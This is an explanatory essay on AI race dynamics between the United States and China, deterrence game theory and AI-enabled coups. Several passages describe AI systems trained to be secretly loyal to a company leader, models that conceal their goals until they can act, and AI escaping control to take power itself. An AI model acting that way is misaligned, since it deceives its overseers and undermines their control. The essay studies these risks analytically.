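This matters less if China is not trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that it is. They see none of the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful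 H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

China's public behaviour is only moderate evidence, because Stalin did not announce his crash programme to build a bomb. But Mazarr similarly reads most reports on Chinese officials as suggesting that they see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could still start racing if Americans convince it that a race is under way.

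American talk of dominance makes that more likely. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took such statements literally would have reason to raise his estimates of p and t.

Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control is a reason to race, because a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack before the United States developed AGI, and that the United States would use the extra time for safety. They expect a race to discourage safety work instead, because developing AGI without regard for safety is faster, so the least cautious competitor may develop it first.

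An alternative proposal is for rival states to share research on keeping AI under control, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The race as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory and reaches a bleaker result. It begins with a single round between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but sabotage is the dominant choice for each, so both sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the invented payoffs below illustrate. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

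| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage leaves the United States 1 point better off whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if neither did.

Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated rounds, because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating and so have more reason to cooperate. One possible explanation is that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how others treat it later, as Patell and Guest note.

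Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. Suppose each act of sabotage in the table above also adds a shared danger that makes both sides worse off by x, perhaps because frightened laboratories hide their work and skimp on safety. A state that sabotages still gains 1 but now also loses x, so if x is greater than 1, each side does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

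A supporter of MAIM would dispute the sign of x. If sabotage slowed a reckless project, it would reduce the shared danger, and both countries would have even more reason to do it. The model's conclusion therefore depends on whether sabotage makes AI development safer or more dangerous, which game theory cannot determine.

How people estimate the payoffs matters just as much. An earlier RAND report assumes that each state decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants' views of that benefit affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but endanger stability. The belief that an AI lead would give a state enormous power can therefore make conflict more likely even if the belief is false.

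### Preparing to ride out the change

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, "AGI Rideout", that would depend less on that belief. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them, rather than aim to win the race or try to slow progress. The strategy borrows from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and is meant to work however AI develops.

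Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and stronger defences across society, including for power grids and other essential services. He thinks terrorists using AI to make a pathogen are a more likely danger than a sudden bid for world domination.

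Resilience would lower s, the chance that sabotage works, by hiding and scattering data centres. It would also lower p, the chance that the leader can dominate the rival, by strengthening defences in the rival's own country. Only the stronger defences make the rival safer. If the United States protected its data centres while China's defences stayed weak, China might conclude that it had to act before the protection was complete. The strategy also depends on defenders having time to adapt, which is a reasonable assumption if progress is gradual but much less so during an intelligence explosion.

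### How a leader could show restraint

The remaining way to reassure a rival is to lower t, and Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do it. They argue that the purpose is to spare the United States a war, though some Americans would see it as a concession to an adversary. They add that American leaders sometimes designed Cold War nuclear forces for stability at the expense of the forces' ability to win.

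A good reputation would help, but a Chinese leader could discount the American restraint in the 1940s that Dustin praises, because an attack then would probably have failed. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, meaning that a state's behaviour under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which new leaders take office or power changes the existing ones.

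Spending money to prove good intentions does not work well either. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any leading state, and an aggressive one would gain another 200 by dominating its rival later. A restrained state would pay up to 50 to look harmless, but an aggressive one would pay up to 250, so no advance payment would let the rival tell them apart.

A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise is better, but in this example it would have to exceed 200. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that severe. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary if the deception benefits them, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that dominates them.

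Patell and Guest consider an escrow arrangement, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit if it attacked a rival. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. Choosing a large enough stake is difficult, because an amount that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. An aggressive leading state might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to act before the host could destroy them.

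The United States could reassure rivals most convincingly by making itself unable to use AI against them. Developers could train American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help with an attack. But users still find ways to make AI do what its developers forbid, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo such training. A rival would have to verify the known systems and be satisfied that no secret ones existed. Even an AI that followed its training might invent something for peaceful purposes that people could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without its restraints.

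Changes in American law would be easier to make and to observe. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and fuller reports on covert operations. The wording would need care, because an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 bill on war powers, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules for secret weapons programmes could also backfire by convincing rivals that such weapons were being developed.

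Partial reassurance may still be enough to turn a rival away from missiles. In the last row of the earlier table, the rival prefers missiles to sabotage because it sees an 80 per cent chance that the leader would trample it. If the leader could reduce that chance to below about 62 per cent, the rival would prefer sabotage. Below about 11 per cent, it would do neither. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

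Private diplomatic assurances have been described as "cheap talk", since an aggressive state can give them as easily as a restrained one. Regular talks still let each side ask whether the other believes its promises, and notice when attitudes are hardening. The talks on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could do this. To do much to change a rival's judgment of whether a state is aggressive, they would have to lead to commitments that outsiders can verify and that a state would lose a lot by breaking.

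## What changes when a small group holds the advantage

Dustin's fifth premise is that only a few people would hold the lead, so what happened to everyone else would depend on what those few wanted. If a government doesn't control the AI, its rivals have little reason to trust its promise not to use the AI against them.

### Why people leave an advantage unused

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", which KatjaGrace defines as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom's example was the American nuclear monopoly. He thought the United States could in theory have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme. It could also have bargained for a United Nations that had no vetoes and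 owned the only nuclear weapons.

Bostrom gave several reasons why people might hold back from using such an advantage. Their aims are usually limited. Few people would stake everything they own on a 50 per cent chance of doubling it, and few governments would risk all their territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, but people mind losing what they have more than they want the extra. Many leaders also have rules they won't break whatever the gain. And because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, leaders hesitate to take drastic steps they can't undo.

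Plotters also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later shut out the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 can shut out the other 15. Anyone who might end up on the losing side has a reason to keep the existing rules.

Finally, conquest by atomic bombing would have caused enormous losses. Bostrom expected a country to be far more tempted to try conquest if it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

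*Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review magazine article based on Bostrom's chapter, concludes that "quintessentially human considerations" stopped the Americans from exploiting their nuclear monopoly. This overstates the role of human nature, since American officials also doubted that an attack would work. Bostrom wrote only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one.

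A company's leaders would face at least as much uncertainty as Truman did, because most of them have never governed a country or fought a war. A head of government would have more experience and perhaps a stronger sense of what the office allows. But whether leaders limit their aims depends on their temperament, and each person's temperament matters more when fewer people decide. If one leader in ten would gamble with the world, there is a 10 per cent chance that a single ruler would do so. In a committee of nine people chosen at random, the chance that most would do so is about 0.1 per cent. Real committees are less safe, because ambitious people tend to seek power and to choose colleagues who agree with them.

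An AI system pursuing its own goals might have none of these limits. Bostrom pointed out that it might always want more, that it might foresee the results of its actions better than people can, and that a single agent has no accomplices to fear. But developers might succeed in giving an AI limited goals.

### The power to refuse

People plotting to seize power fear one another because each needs the others' help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In 1973, when President Nixon wanted the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal dismissed, the two most senior officials in the Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss him. A third official obeyed, but the public outcry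 helped to end Nixon's presidency.

The fewer people a plan needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. If it needs 100 people, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance that none of the other five refuses is 77 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real plots can survive some refusals and people often wait to see what others do. But soldiers do often refuse to help with coups, and Davidson and colleagues consider such reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history.

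AI systems could also refuse illegal orders, but if all of an army's robots run the same model, they may all obey or all refuse. That model could be a better safeguard than 100 soldiers or no safeguard at all, depending on how developers had trained it and who could retrain it. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's training determines how the whole army behaves.

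The atomic bomb reduced the number of people a government needed to destroy a city, but not the number it needed to occupy a country. AI could make occupation possible with fewer people too, by replacing soldiers and police with robots, so it might do more than the bomb did to help a small group rule.

AI could also weaken the public's restraint on an elected government without a coup. If machines did the fighting, voters would have fewer relatives at risk and might object less to a new war than war-weary Americans would have in the late 1940s.

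### How a small group could take over a state

Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of it, each thinking about as fast as a person. The range is wide because estimates of how much computation a human brain does differ by a factor of 10,000.

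In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first if the two conflict. The robots would then obey some illegal orders from the head of state. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots, and the head of state may only want faster obedience.

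Davidson and colleagues also worry that the head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor until the armed forces bought one of these AIs. Experimenters have already built models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, but Davidson and colleagues accept that such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

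A few people might also keep the strongest AI to themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI does the research, fewer employees will need access. Davidson sees a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will match three years of earlier progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. If so, a company that waited four months to release a model could be three years ahead of its customers. Its leaders might not need to control the whole army to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

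Plotters could also come from outside the army. According to the summary of an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force, and elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

### Objections to the coup argument

An AI's secret loyalties may be hard to hide. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. Davidson and colleagues mention that defenders can test a model on any input they like, study what happens inside it and search its training data for signs of tampering. These methods work best when auditors have full access and AI about as good as the developer's, and a company with a long lead could deny them both.

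There may also be too many competitors for any one group to get far ahead. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts four groups that trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. Followers can also catch up cheaply, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless expect rising costs, automated research and perhaps a government takeover to reduce the number of leading projects. The short leads measured in 2026 are evidence against this prediction so far, but they are weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the research.

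The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes a government that gives its largely automated military an order and finds that the machines do not obey. He is talking about AI that has escaped human control, but the same thing could happen to someone staging a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only until the AI took power for itself.

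People helping to plot a coup have a reason to quit before it succeeds. Afterward, the new ruler could use AI to replace even his closest allies, and they would have no way to hold him to his promises. Because of this assurance problem, helpers are most likely to refuse while the plotter still needs them. The problem is less of an obstacle if he never tells them what they are helping with.

Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many powerful people would want to seize power in this way, and they believe safeguards could make the risk very low. Their case is strongest as an account of what AI could make possible. Whether a coup would happen also depends on how carefully governments introduce AI and on whether anyone gets a long enough lead.

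### From one state to the rest of the world

A state may be able to dominate others without any small group inside it having that power. One of KatjaGrace's readers suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities early and quickly made more bombs. She replied that, even so, it would have been hard for any small group involved to do the same. The scientists who understood the bomb had no air force, and the crews who could drop it relied on others to make more.

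*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the 2025 paper, suggests that anyone who wanted to take over the world might do best to first take over the United States or whichever other country led in AI. They would have to gain control of the AI, use it to seize the state, stay ahead of other countries, overcome those countries' nuclear weapons and make their people obey. An elected American government seeking the same power would also face the last three steps.

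Davidson and colleagues suggest that a small group that had taken power could then stop other countries from developing powerful AI, invent weapons as important as nuclear ones, or make its economy grow much faster than anyone else's. Shulman likewise thinks a major power left out of a rapid industrial expansion would be "helpless" before one that had gone through it. But each of these takes time, and nuclear-armed rivals could respond before it was finished.

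A coup would give its leaders the country's weapons and its lead in AI, but it could endanger that lead. Foreign suppliers might stop selling chips to the new regime. Rivals would probably trust the regime less, which could lead them to attack before it grew stronger.

It is also unclear whether a state that won an AI race could maintain its own internal stability, as Amadori and colleagues point out.

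### Three holders of the same AI

If AI could design and direct a drone army strong enough to defeat any country without nuclear weapons, what its holder could do with it would depend partly on who could stop them.

An elected government with a divided public would need its legislature to pay for the drones and its courts to accept how it used them. If enough voters disliked the war, they could vote the government out. Knowing this, other governments might doubt its threats. But they might also trust its promises more, because breaking a public agreement could cause it trouble at home.

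A ruler who needs nobody's consent can carry out a threat as soon as he decides to, but nobody at home can make him keep a promise. A target will give up at most (p − q) times the loss from the punishment, where p is its chance of being punished if it refuses and q is its chance if it complies. The table uses invented figures and sets that loss at 100.

| Who makes the threat | p | q | Most the target would give up |
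|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Ruler who needs no consent | 50% | 40% | 10 |

On these figures, the ruler is more frightening but gains less from threats. His advantage is in brute force, which works whether or not the victim believes his promises. He could occupy a country with drones, and no parliament or public could call them back. For people in countries without nuclear weapons, this would be the worst of the three cases.

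A company that leads in AI is vulnerable in a way that a government is not, because its computers are in a country where the state controls the police and army. The state could cut off the company's electricity, arrest its directors or seize its data centres. Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's summary, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He allowed for an exception if AI improved so abruptly that a company's share of the world's resources jumped from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent.

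The company would therefore have to act before the government understood what it could do, or become too important to seize. *AI-Enabled Coups* briefly mentions a legal way to do this, in which a company outgrows the state. If the company began with 1 per cent of the country's output and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half of the total after about twelve years. A government that was paying attention would have plenty of time to tax it, break it up or take it over. Secret loyalties are more dangerous because the state could go on believing it was in control.

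Confiscating the AI might only move it from one small group to another. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes this happening in AI 2027, one of the organisation's earlier scenarios. The government partly nationalises AI in time, and the company's chief executive becomes one of several members of the committee that oversees it. AI Futures Project is unhappy with how much power even this committee has. It also thinks it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become the effective dictator of the world.

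### Who controls the most capable AI in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, a handful of American companies were competing to develop the most capable AI, and no person or company had a monopoly on it. Within each company, a small group decided who could use the strongest models and for what.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Axios. Limiting access makes it harder for criminals to use the model, but it also means fewer people have its strongest abilities. Restrictions on customers don't limit what a company's own leaders can do. Davidson and colleagues had warned that chief executives might demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, and that employees would struggle to stop them.

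The American government's main response that month was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Musk, whose remark about the bomb began Dustin's post, signed for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as saying that the companies understand "they have to self-police".

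Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A board committee independent of management should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and the text acknowledges that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

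If the companies keep to the accord, it could make accidents less likely and give outsiders a better chance of discovering a secret loyalty. A board committee might also restrain a chief executive, as long as he can't replace its members. Either would be better than a company that checks only itself.

But the accord is mainly about whether AI does what its developers intend. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" and that their models do not break into other systems "in unintended ways". If an owner intended to use AI to seize power, an AI that helped would still be behaving as intended.

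Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, shared access to the strongest AI, and limits on how much military AI any one person can direct. The accord's four steps require none of these, and they don't limit what a president may do with AI that the government buys for its own officials and soldiers.
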